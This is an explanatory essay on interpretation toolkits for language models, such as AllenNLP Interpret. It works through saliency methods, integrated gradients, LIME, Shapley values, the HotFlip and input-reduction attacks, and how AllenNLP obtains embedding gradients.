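# Interpretation toolkits for language models and the barriers to using explanation methods

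## What is an interpretation toolkit, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An interpretation toolkit is a software library that offers several explanation methods through one interface for many models. An explanation method is a procedure for finding out why a model gave a particular output, such as why a program classified a film review as negative or why a chatbot continued a sentence with a particular word. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, have published many of these methods, often with code that runs only on the model they studied. A toolkit lets people apply several of them to a different model without rewriting the code for each one.

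*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) describes an early interpretation toolkit for text. The toolkit is named after AllenNLP, the Allen Institute for AI's library for building language-processing models. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents Google's counterpart, which runs in a web browser. Both papers start from the question "why did my model make this prediction?"

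### How a language model turns text into scores

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to every word that might follow. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model has a table that holds a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The embeddings of the tokens in the text pass through a stack of a dozen to a hundred or so layers. In each layer, an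 attention block carries information from one position in the text to another, a feedforward block transforms each position separately, and both add their results to the running list of numbers for that position. The numbers the model computes in these layers are its activations. After the last layer, another table of numbers converts the activations at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If a model had only two tokens to choose from, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%.

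A person can read the tokens that go into a language model and the probabilities that come out. Everything in between is arithmetic on long lists of unlabeled numbers. Explanation methods try to make that arithmetic understandable.

Some language models classify text and others generate it, and the difference matters for explaining them. A classifier takes in a whole text and returns a score for each of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Engineers often build classifiers by further training an encoder, a model that uses the words on both sides of any position. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known encoder. The models behind chatbots are decoders. A decoder uses only the text so far, produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so an answer of a hundred words takes a hundred or more predictions. A decoder can also classify. Jurafsky and Martin show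 how to do this by giving it a prompt that ends in "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

Any explanation needs a target, the single number it explains. For a classifier, the obvious target is the score of the label the model chose. For a generator, someone has to decide which token's logit to explain or how to combine many of them, and different choices may lead to different explanations of the same answer.

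### What it means to explain one prediction

Most methods in these toolkits give local explanations, which deal with one input and one output, rather than global explanations, which describe the model as a whole. A local explanation can take several quite different forms.

An explanation can take the form of a shaded text. Wallace and colleagues gave BERT the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient." BERT's top guesses for the blank were "nurse" (47.1%), "woman" (16.4%) and "doctor" (10.0%). The toolkit then computed the input gradient for each token, which is the rate at which a chosen output number changes as the token's embedding changes, and reduced it to one score per token. A score for how much a token contributed to an output is called an attribution, and a display that shades each token by its attribution is called a saliency map. Here the map highlighted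 "her" and "emergency". Wallace and colleagues read this as a sign that BERT uses the gendered pronoun to arrive at "nurse". That seems likely enough, but the map alone is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores have no sign. They show that the output is sensitive to "her", but not whether the word makes "nurse" more or less likely.

The natural next step would be to replace "her" with "his" and see whether the guesses change. Perturbation methods change or remove part of the input and measure the effect on the output. The simplest ones delete one token at a time. If deleting a token lowers the probability of the predicted word from 0.9 to 0.6, that token gets an attribution of 0.3.

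An adversarial attack also edits the input, but it searches for an edit that exposes what the model relies on. One example from AllenNLP Interpret starts with a film review that the model rates positive: "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" The HotFlip attack replaces "anyone" with "inadequate", and the rating flips to negative. The new sentence is nonsense, but a human reader would still take it for a recommendation. The attack shows developers that one negative word can outweigh "interesting" and "recommend". Another attack in the toolkit removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction. On a model that tags names in a sentence, it left only "in downtown", which was still enough for the model to tag a place.

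To see what happens inside the model, which neither shading nor editing shows, researchers look at activations, usually with hooks, pieces of code attached to a part of the model that read or change what passes through it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which its model Claude was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The researchers found an intermediate step before the right answer, "Austin", which Claude could otherwise have recalled straight from memory. Features (patterns in the activations that stand for a recognisable idea) for Dallas being in Texas were followed by others for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the model used the intermediate step to reach its answer.

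A language model's activations are rarely sorted into distinct ideas. A common tool for sorting them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The work is slow and gives only partial results. Anthropic's researchers reported that even on short prompts, their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding what it found took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words.

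These approaches also require different levels of access to the model. To delete words and measure the effect, a user only needs to run the model and read its scores. Using gradients or activations requires the model itself, which companies that sell access over the internet generally do not release.

### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

An explanation of a model's output can be plausible without being faithful. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects how the model actually reached its output. For example, a saliency map that highlights "her" next to "nurse" is easy to believe whether or not it is correct, because it matches what many people already suspect about language models. The field mostly uses this distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) framed it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

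A language model can give a clear, sensible explanation of its answer that is wrong about how it produced that answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its activations showed that one path in the model had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model had combined the results. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the explanation more carefully.

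Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about people acting on unfaithful explanations, which don't reflect the model's real reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than any alternative.

They also argue that people's reactions cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, and they support this with a thought experiment. Suppose an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the outputs with the nicer-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it. The highlights would still say nothing true about how the model works. So a user study can show that a tool is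 useful while leaving its faithfulness entirely open. (The reverse holds too: a perfectly faithful explanation might be too complicated for anyone to use.)

Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation and will be inaccurate for some inputs, so one can always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both their distinction and their graded view of faithfulness.

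### Who wants explanations, and for what

Wallace and colleagues had two groups of users in mind: practitioners who want to understand a model they are building or running, and researchers who develop explanation methods and want to know whether a new one works.

At about the time AllenNLP Interpret came out, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. The interviews covered all kinds of machine learning, not only text. In organisations that used explanations, the main users were the engineers who had built the model, and they were looking for faults. Members of the public affected by the model's decisions seldom saw the explanations. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, still cites this finding,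 along with other research warning that data scientists often over-trust and misuse explanation tools.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) focuses on language models and draws on interviews with fifteen practitioners and academics. Debugging came up again, but the most common motive was to justify a model's outputs to somebody else, such as a client, a user or a regulator. An engineer who relies on an unfaithful explanation will probably lose some time fixing the wrong thing and then notice. But a plausible explanation can reassure a client even if it is wrong, and the error may never be discovered. The interviewees did, however, name faithfulness as one of the qualities that make an explanation useful.

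Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the faithfulness of an explanation method depends on the model and the task. If so, a researcher who tests a method on one sentiment classifier learns little about how well it works for question answering, and has to run it on many models to learn anything general. If the code was written for a single model, the researcher has to rewrite it for each new one.

### The 2019 diagnosis

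Wallace and colleagues set out to solve this problem. They wrote that plenty of open-source code for explanation methods existed in 2019, but most of it was for computer vision, worked for only one model or task, or covered only a few methods. Practitioners therefore found it hard to explain their own models. As a result, in the paper's words, "model developers rarely leverage interpretations" and so lack a robust understanding of their systems. Researchers also could not easily evaluate their methods on more than one model.

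The proposed solution was a shared framework, which is appealing partly because it requires less code. AllenNLP Interpret launched with five interpretation methods and six language tasks. Writing each pairing separately would take thirty pieces of code, but with a common interface between methods and models, about eleven would be enough.

The paper supports one part of its diagnosis better than the other. It illustrates the state of the code with examples, including several tools that display the internals of specific language models and one that attacks only reading-comprehension systems. But it gives no survey, usage figures, citation or other evidence that the state of the code is why developers rarely used explanations. That is normal in a six-page paper presenting software, and the claim is plausible. However, developers might equally have ignored explanation methods because they could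 do little with the results or had no way of knowing whether to believe them, and better code would not help much with either problem.

The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues give some reason to take the alternatives seriously. Bhatt and colleagues hardly mention code that fits only one model among the reasons organisations made so little use of explanations. They report that explanations often clashed with the judgement of subject experts, some took too long to compute for real-time use, some raised privacy concerns, and organisations often lacked a clear idea of what they wanted an explanation for. These findings don't directly test the 2019 diagnosis, since many of them concern showing explanations to end users. The people who gave these reasons also mostly worked where explanations were already in use, so they would not have included a team that gave up at the installation stage.

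Part of the complaint still holds seven years later. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that people outside the research community rarely adopt these methods because they need a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised libraries. Those libraries were meant to make the methods easier to use, but learning them is now one of the obstacles. The paper adds that outsiders are especially unlikely to adopt the methods when a simpler alternative exists, which is not a software problem. If code had been the main barrier, use should have grown as shared toolkits spread, and the practitioners who still held back should mostly have complained about software. Toolkits would have done little to increase demand if the barrier was the explanations themselves, even though they made explanations easier to produce.

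## How do saliency maps and word-changing attacks work on text?

AllenNLP Interpret has three methods that produce saliency maps (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) and two attacks (HotFlip and input reduction). Gradient times input, leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP are common alternatives for scoring tokens. The scoring methods can give very different scores for the same prediction, often because they measure different things.

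A toy classifier makes the differences easy to see. Suppose a film review consists of the words "brilliant" and "moving", each word carries evidence of 1, and the model's score for "positive" is the smaller of 1 and the total evidence:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

With both words present, the evidence adds up to 2 and the score is 1. Either word alone would also give 1, and an empty review would give 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a small network like this to illustrate saturation, where the score has reached its maximum and more evidence no longer raises it. A real classifier that already assigns a label 99% probability is also close to saturation.

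### Gradients at a single point

To compute input gradients, a toolkit runs the model forward to get the score $f(x)$, then makes one backward pass through the layers, as in training, to get the gradients for all the tokens. For a token with embedding $x_i$, the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ contains the score's rate of change with respect to each number in the embedding.

In the toy review, a single number represents each word. Making "brilliant" slightly stronger or weaker changes the total evidence to 2.01 or 1.99, but the score stays at 1, so the gradient is 0 for both words.

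Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its rate of change and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product:

$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

This makes most sense for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so weight times input is exactly what each input contributed. For other models it is an approximation, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly compares the text with an input of all zeros. In the toy review it gives 1 × 0 = 0 for each word. Researchers still use it because it takes so little compute. *ABLE* (2026), which compares large language models by their attributions, uses it by default, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per text.

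AllenNLP Interpret differentiates the loss instead of the score. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a label. Wallace and colleagues use the model's own prediction as that label, rather than the correct one, because they want to explain what the model did. The loss falls when the probability rises, so using the loss instead of the score flips the sign of every gradient.

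SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here each $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that an image classifier's gradients could change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person, and suspected that this made saliency maps speckled. They got the clearest maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. For text, Wallace and colleagues add small noise to every embedding, so the resulting inputs don't correspond to actual words. The original evidence came from looking at pictures, with no correct answer to compare against, so we can infer little from it about how well the method works on sentences.

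The noise level determines how far the noisy copies are from the actual text. Small noise changes nothing in the toy review, because the total evidence stays well above 1 and the gradient stays at 0. With much larger noise ($\sigma = 1$), about 24% of the copies fall below the ceiling, and each word gets an attribution of about 0.24.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a way around saturation. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input, collecting gradients on the way:

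$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is $x'$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full input). In practice, the software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line from baseline to input, averages the results and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value.

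In the toy review, both words start at a baseline of (0, 0) and increase together. Until each word reaches 0.5, their total is below 1 and the score has a gradient of 1 for each word. After that, the score is flat and the gradient is 0. The average gradient over the whole line is 0.5, so each word gets 0.5.

These attributions add up to 1, which is the score of the full review minus the score of the baseline. Integrated gradients attributions always add up to this difference, apart from the error of using finitely many points, a property called completeness. Users can easily check the sum, and if it doesn't match the change in score, they need more points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. But completeness doesn't show that the credit went to the right words,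 since a split of 0.9 and 0.1 would also add up to 1.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the toy baseline were (0.5, 0.5), the score would already be 1 at the start of the line, and both words would get 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. For pictures, they use a black image. For text, they suggest embeddings made entirely of zeros because, they argue, training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They concede that no real text produces such an input. Other options are the embedding of a special token, such as the mask token, which marks a blank in BERT's training, or the padding token, which fills unused space after a short text.

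In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took ordinary classification data and added examples in which made-up tokens determined the label. BERT learned the planted rule almost perfectly, while a copy trained without those examples scored 50% on the same test, no better than guessing. They could therefore be confident that the model relied on the planted tokens, and they measured how many of these tokens each method ranked at the top.

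On short texts with one planted token, integrated gradients ranked that token first in 29% of cases with a zero baseline, 71% with the mask token and 79% with the padding token. On film reviews about ten times as long, the figures were 59%, 99% and 28%. Padding was therefore the best baseline on one dataset and the worst on the other. The mask token was mostly the better choice, but these results come from a single training run, so I would not assume they hold for other models.

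(Whether one explains the probability or the logit can also matter here. In a two-class model like theirs, switching between them multiplies every token's gradient at a given point by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Integrated gradients combines many points at which that number differs, and it was the only gradient method whose results noticeably changed.)

### Methods that remove words

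Leave-one-out is the simple perturbation method that deletes one word at a time. In symbols, the attribution of word $i$ is

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the same idea to phrases, single embedding dimensions and units inside the network. It also covers cases where a deletion improves the model's decision, a sign that the model was relying on the wrong thing.

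In the toy review, deleting either "brilliant" or "moving" leaves the score at 1 because the other word is still there. This method therefore gives both words an importance of 0, failing because of saturation, as the gradient does.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes several words at a time. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the software creates many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the scores from which words are present, choosing the weights that minimise

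$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is a copy of the text, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which of the original words it contains, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Limiting the number of words in the explanation keeps it readable. The fitted weights are the attributions. Like leave-one-out, LIME needs only the model's scores.

The toy review has only four versions: both words, either word alone, and neither. Their scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each word 0.5 and adds a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 for the full review, above the model's maximum of 1. If the full review has weight 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the empty version 0.1, each word's attribution drops to 0.2. Both fits are computed correctly, but a linear fit can't match a score that reaches its ceiling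 after one word, and the weights determine which versions it fits worst.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns users not to overlook the procedure's sources of uncertainty. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, going from 100 to 1,000 copies often improved LIME's ranking, especially for longer texts, but using 3,000 added little. Replacing words with the unknown-word token also worked better on average than deleting them.

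Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Applied to text, they add the words one at a time, record how much each word changes the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order. With $F$ as the set of all words and $S$ as the words already present, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

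The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The two words in the toy review can be added in two orders. "Brilliant" raises the score from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.5. The average for "moving" is also 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They prove that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties together. The attributions plus a constant (the score with nothing known) equal the model's score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input's contribution grows or stays the same. They also show that LIME would produce Shapley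 values if it used a particular set of weights, which force LIME's linear model to match the original model exactly on the full text and the empty one. This version of LIME is called Kernel SHAP.

The proof doesn't specify what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the score over what the missing words might have been, given the words that remain. This is hard to compute, so software often uses a fixed or random replacement instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches generally agree only when the inputs are independent, and words in a sentence are not. If "recommended" is removed from the phrase "highly recommended" in a review, averaging over likely words after "highly" would mostly bring back "recommended" or something equally positive, and the score would hardly change, whereas a blank would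 remove the evidence altogether.

### Why the answers differ

The table shows what each method measures, the attribution it gives each word of the toy review, and roughly how much computation it needs for a twenty-word text.

| Method | What a user finds out | Toy review | Typical cost, twenty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would a slight change to this word move the score? | 0 | 1 forward and backward pass |
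| Gradient times input | What would this word contribute if the model were linear with the slope found here? | 0 | 1 forward and backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Would a slight change move the score, averaged over nearby inputs? | 0 with small noise | about 50 forward and backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise from the baseline came through this word as all words grew together? | 0.5 | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
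| Leave-one-out | Would the score drop without this word? | 0 | 21 forward passes |
| LIME | What weight does this word get in a linear fit to texts with words missing? | 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the weighting | about 1,000 forward passes |
| Shapley values | How much does this word add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 0.5 | 1,048,576 forward passes if exact |

All of these numbers are right, depending on the question. Cutting "brilliant" would not change the model's output, so 0 is the correct attribution for the effect of that cut. But attributions of 0 for both words can't explain the score of 1, since an empty review scores 0. The two words play identical roles, so the only fair way to divide that score is evenly.

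An attribution of 0.5 doesn't mean that the score would fall by half without the word. A second model that averages the two words' evidence also scores 1 on the full review, and integrated gradients and Shapley values again give each word 0.5. But deleting either word from this model's input does cut the score to 0.5. A user would have to run leave-one-out as well to tell this model, which needs both words for a full score, from the first, for which either word is enough.

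Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result on the toy review because both treat interchangeable words equally and both add up to the change in score, so the words must get 0.5 each. The methods can differ elsewhere, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model whose score is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. As both inputs grow along the line from the baseline, the one that ends at 1 is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values split the credit evenly because neither input raises the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right to me, since integrated gradients identifies the input that limits the score, while Shapley values reflect the need for both inputs.

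Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They want researchers to report the baseline, the treatment of missing inputs and similar choices with every saliency map.

### Reducing a token's gradient to one number

A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so a token's gradient does too. A saliency map needs one score per token, so making one also involves choosing how to reduce each gradient to a single number, which the toy review doesn't show.

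For a token with embedding (1, 1) and gradient (0.5, −1), the L2 norm of the gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is about 1.12. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 1.5. The mean is −0.25. The dot product with the embedding, used in gradient times input, is −0.5. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that earlier studies differ over whether to use the mean or the L2 norm.

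Both norms show how sensitive the score is to the token but not in which direction. The mean keeps a sign, but positive and negative rates can cancel, so a token with a gradient of (5, −5) would get 0. The dot product has a clearer meaning. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) points out that it equals the rate at which the score would change if the input contained slightly more of that token.

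Wallace and colleagues take the L2 norm for all three of their saliency methods, so the map for "nurse" could not show whether "her" made the prediction more or less likely. With integrated gradients, taking the norm also destroys completeness. Suppose two tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers, have integrated gradients of (0.6, −0.4) and (0.3, 0.5). Adding each token's entries gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.8, which together make up a change in score of 1. The L2 norms are about 0.72 and 0.58. They add up to 1.30, which corresponds to nothing in the model, and the token that contributed less now has the darker shading. A user of such a map also can't check whether the software used enough points.

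The L2 norm nevertheless did very well in the planted-token tests. For BERT, the plain gradient with an L2 norm found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine test conditions. The plain gradient with the mean found 34% to 46%, and gradient times input found 29% to 59%. Even the best version of integrated gradients did much worse than the L2 norm. The ranking changed for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. With the LSTM, gradient times input always found the planted token when the rule involved only one, but it found 35% to 92% of them when the rule involved two. The L2 norm did poorly on one dataset even with one planted token, and it found only about half of them when the rule involved two.

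I think a method can score well on these tests by locating the tokens a model relies on, which doesn't require a sign. A developer looking for suspicious words in a BERT classifier could reasonably start with the L2 norm, but it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

### HotFlip

The dot product also makes it possible to estimate what would happen if one token replaced another. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this to build an attack. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_b$ that of a candidate and $J$ the loss, then

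$$\text{change in loss} \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_a} J$$

A higher loss means the model is less confident in the label, so the attacker wants the swap with the largest positive value.

Suppose the current embedding is again (1, 1) and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −1). A candidate with embedding (2, 0) differs from the current token by (1, −1), so the estimated change in loss is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = +1.5. A candidate with embedding (0, 1) differs by (−1, 0), which gives −0.5. HotFlip would choose (2, 0), since the other swap should lower the loss and make the model more confident.

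HotFlip is fast because it estimates the effect of every possible single-token swap from one forward and backward pass. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a twenty-token text allows about 600,000 such swaps, and testing each one directly would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip can then make the best swap, recompute the gradient and repeat until the prediction changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits at each step instead of only the best one. Wallace and colleagues add a targeted version, which looks for swaps that push the model towards a label the user picks.

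The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate from one embedding to another, though the two can be far apart. In the toy review, for example, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of every swap is 0. But replacing "brilliant" with a word that carries evidence of −1 would bring the total to 0 and lower the score from 1 to 0. A tool therefore has to run the model on the edited text to check whether the attack worked.

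Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly swapped single characters. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a news classifier's label from World (57%) to Sci/Tech (95%). Such edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Swapping whole words is harder to do fairly, because changing "good" to "bad" ought to change the label. The researchers therefore required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left very common words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Replacing "anyone" with "inadequate", as AllenNLP Interpret did, would have broken the part-of-speech rule.

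### Input reduction

Input reduction, the attack that cut a longer sentence down to "in downtown", removes the least important word, runs the model again, recomputes the importances and repeats. It stops before a removal that would change the predicted label, though the model's confidence may fall along the way. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) defines a word's importance by leave-one-out, but estimates it with gradient times input to save time. To find shorter results, Feng and colleagues also use beam search, trying up to five of the least important words at each step.

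One classifier predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Given "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", it labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction with 97.7% confidence. Input reduction cut the second sentence to the word "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction, with 70.6% confidence. People usually can't make sense of such reduced inputs, which raises doubts about the models as well as about saliency maps.

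The sign of the importance score also matters here. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a word that lowers the model's confidence in its prediction has negative importance and is removed first. If a tool ranked words by L2 norm instead, a word that strongly lowered confidence would rank as important and might remain until the end.

In the toy review, both words have an importance of 0, so the procedure may remove either. If it removes "moving", the score stays at 1. Removing "brilliant" as well would bring the score to 0, so the procedure stops. The result correctly shows that "brilliant" is enough for a positive label, but "moving" would have been enough too and was left out only because of an arbitrary tie-break.

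## Why is an explanation method hard to move to a new model, and how did AllenNLP Interpret do it?

The formulas for gradient methods treat a model as a function that takes one embedding per token and returns one score, but few models come in that form. One model may pick out a stretch of text as the answer to a question while another labels every word in a sentence, and the two may turn words into embeddings differently. Anyone who wants to run SmoothGrad on both has to work out from each model's code which number to differentiate and where the embeddings are.

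It is easy to compute the wrong gradient, even with one small model. In the forum thread *Retrieving embedding gradients*, a user of PyTorch, the library on which AllenNLP and much other research code runs, tried several ways of getting gradients for a two-class text model and got different results because they computed different quantities. Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's embedding table gives one gradient per vocabulary word, so a word that occurs twice in the text gets a single combined gradient. Differentiating it with respect to the embedded text gives one gradient per position. Differentiating the model's output instead of its loss explains a different number. PyTorch computes any of these without a warning.

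AllenNLP Interpret makes such choices once, in shared code, for models in the AllenNLP library.

### One number from any kind of output

A sentiment classifier makes one decision per text, while a tagging model makes one per word. A coreference model groups expressions that refer to the same person or thing into clusters, and the number and size of the clusters aren't known in advance.

Wallace and colleagues used the training loss as their target. Every AllenNLP model has a `forward()` function that runs the model and also returns the loss if the caller supplies the correct answer. Training requires a loss, so whoever built the model has already written code that reduces its output to one number, however complicated that output is. To explain a prediction, the toolkit runs the model on the text, then runs it again with the model's own prediction in place of the correct answer to get the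 loss.

The function `predictions_to_labeled_instances()` handles the middle step. (In AllenNLP, an instance is one example, meaning a text and any labels that go with it.) For a classifier, the function attaches the most probable label to the text, and for a reading-comprehension model, it attaches the predicted answer span. The function belongs to the model's Predictor, a thin wrapper that takes in raw text and returns a prediction. This function is the only code in the design that someone has to write for a particular kind of model.

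When the output has several parts, the function returns an instance for each one. In an example from AllenNLP's documentation, a named-entity model, which tags names, finds a person ("Mary"), a place ("Seattle") and an organization ("Microsoft Research") in the sentence "Mary went to Seattle to visit Microsoft Research". The function makes three copies of the sentence. Each copy keeps the label for one of these names and marks all the other words as "outside", the label for words that aren't part of a name. For coreference, the function makes one copy per cluster. Each copy has its own loss and therefore its own gradients, so a user can explain the "Seattle" label separately from the others.

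The separation is incomplete, though, because a tagger's loss normally covers every word, including the ones that the function has relabeled. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a 90% probability of being a location, and gives "Mary" 95% for person and 3% for outside. In the copy for "Seattle", that word adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss, while "Mary", now labeled outside, adds −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of a word's assigned label is that label's probability minus 1, which is −0.1 for "Seattle" and −0.97 for "Mary". A saliency map meant to explain "Seattle" could therefore mostly show what mattered for "Mary". Wallace and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which doesn't arise in a sentence with only one name.

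The "in downtown" example shows the whole procedure on a structured output. A named-entity model tagged a person, an organization and a location in one sentence, so the function returned three instances. Input reduction then shortened the sentence separately for each tag. The word "named" was enough for the person tag, "at" for the organization tag and "in downtown" for the location tag.

Wallace and colleagues list the last of these under "finding decision rules". "In downtown" would be a sensible rule for predicting a location, since whatever is in downtown is usually a place. "At" seems a much poorer reason to predict an organization, because people are also at home or at lunch. But the test only shows that these words were enough in one sentence. To call them rules, a developer would want to run the model on many sentences that contain "in downtown", including some where a location tag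 would be wrong. The toolkit supports this kind of work because it can run on a batch of texts without its web pages, which Wallace and colleagues recommend for combining results across examples.

The toolkit still has some code for particular tasks. The function for taggers handles only one labeling scheme, in which a prefix on each tag shows whether a word begins, continues or ends a name or is a whole name by itself. A model that uses another scheme would need new code. Input reduction also has a special case for named entities, probably because a tagger returns one label per word, so deleting a word shortens its output. The toolkit recognizes these models by looking for a data field named "tags". AllenNLP's documentation calls this check "brittle". It could fail if someone renamed the field, or apply by mistake to a different kind of model with a field of that name.

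### Finding the embeddings

The next problem is where to measure the gradient, because AllenNLP models in 2019 used several kinds of embeddings. Some looked up each word in a fixed table of vectors, so "bank" always had the same vector. Others used ELMo, a network that builds a word's embedding from its spelling and then adjusts it to the surrounding sentence, or BERT, which reads pieces of words. A model could also combine several representations of the same word. Code written for a fixed table can't find the right gradient in all of these models.

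AllenNLP already had a common interface for embeddings, TokenEmbedder, which takes token IDs and returns their embeddings. AllenNLP's *text field embedder* page describes the layer above it, which accepts named representations such as "words" and "characters" and returns one embedded text. Because every kind of embedding passes through the same interface, the toolkit can attach a backward hook there. During the backward pass, PyTorch runs this hook when the gradients reach that point in the model, and the hook saves them.

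A second function, `get_gradients()`, attaches the hook, runs the model on the labeled instance, computes the gradients of the loss and removes the hook, according to AllenNLP's *predictor* page. It returns the gradients and the model's output. If the model takes two texts, such as a question and a passage, the function returns separate gradients for each, and a user who runs an attack has to specify which text to alter.

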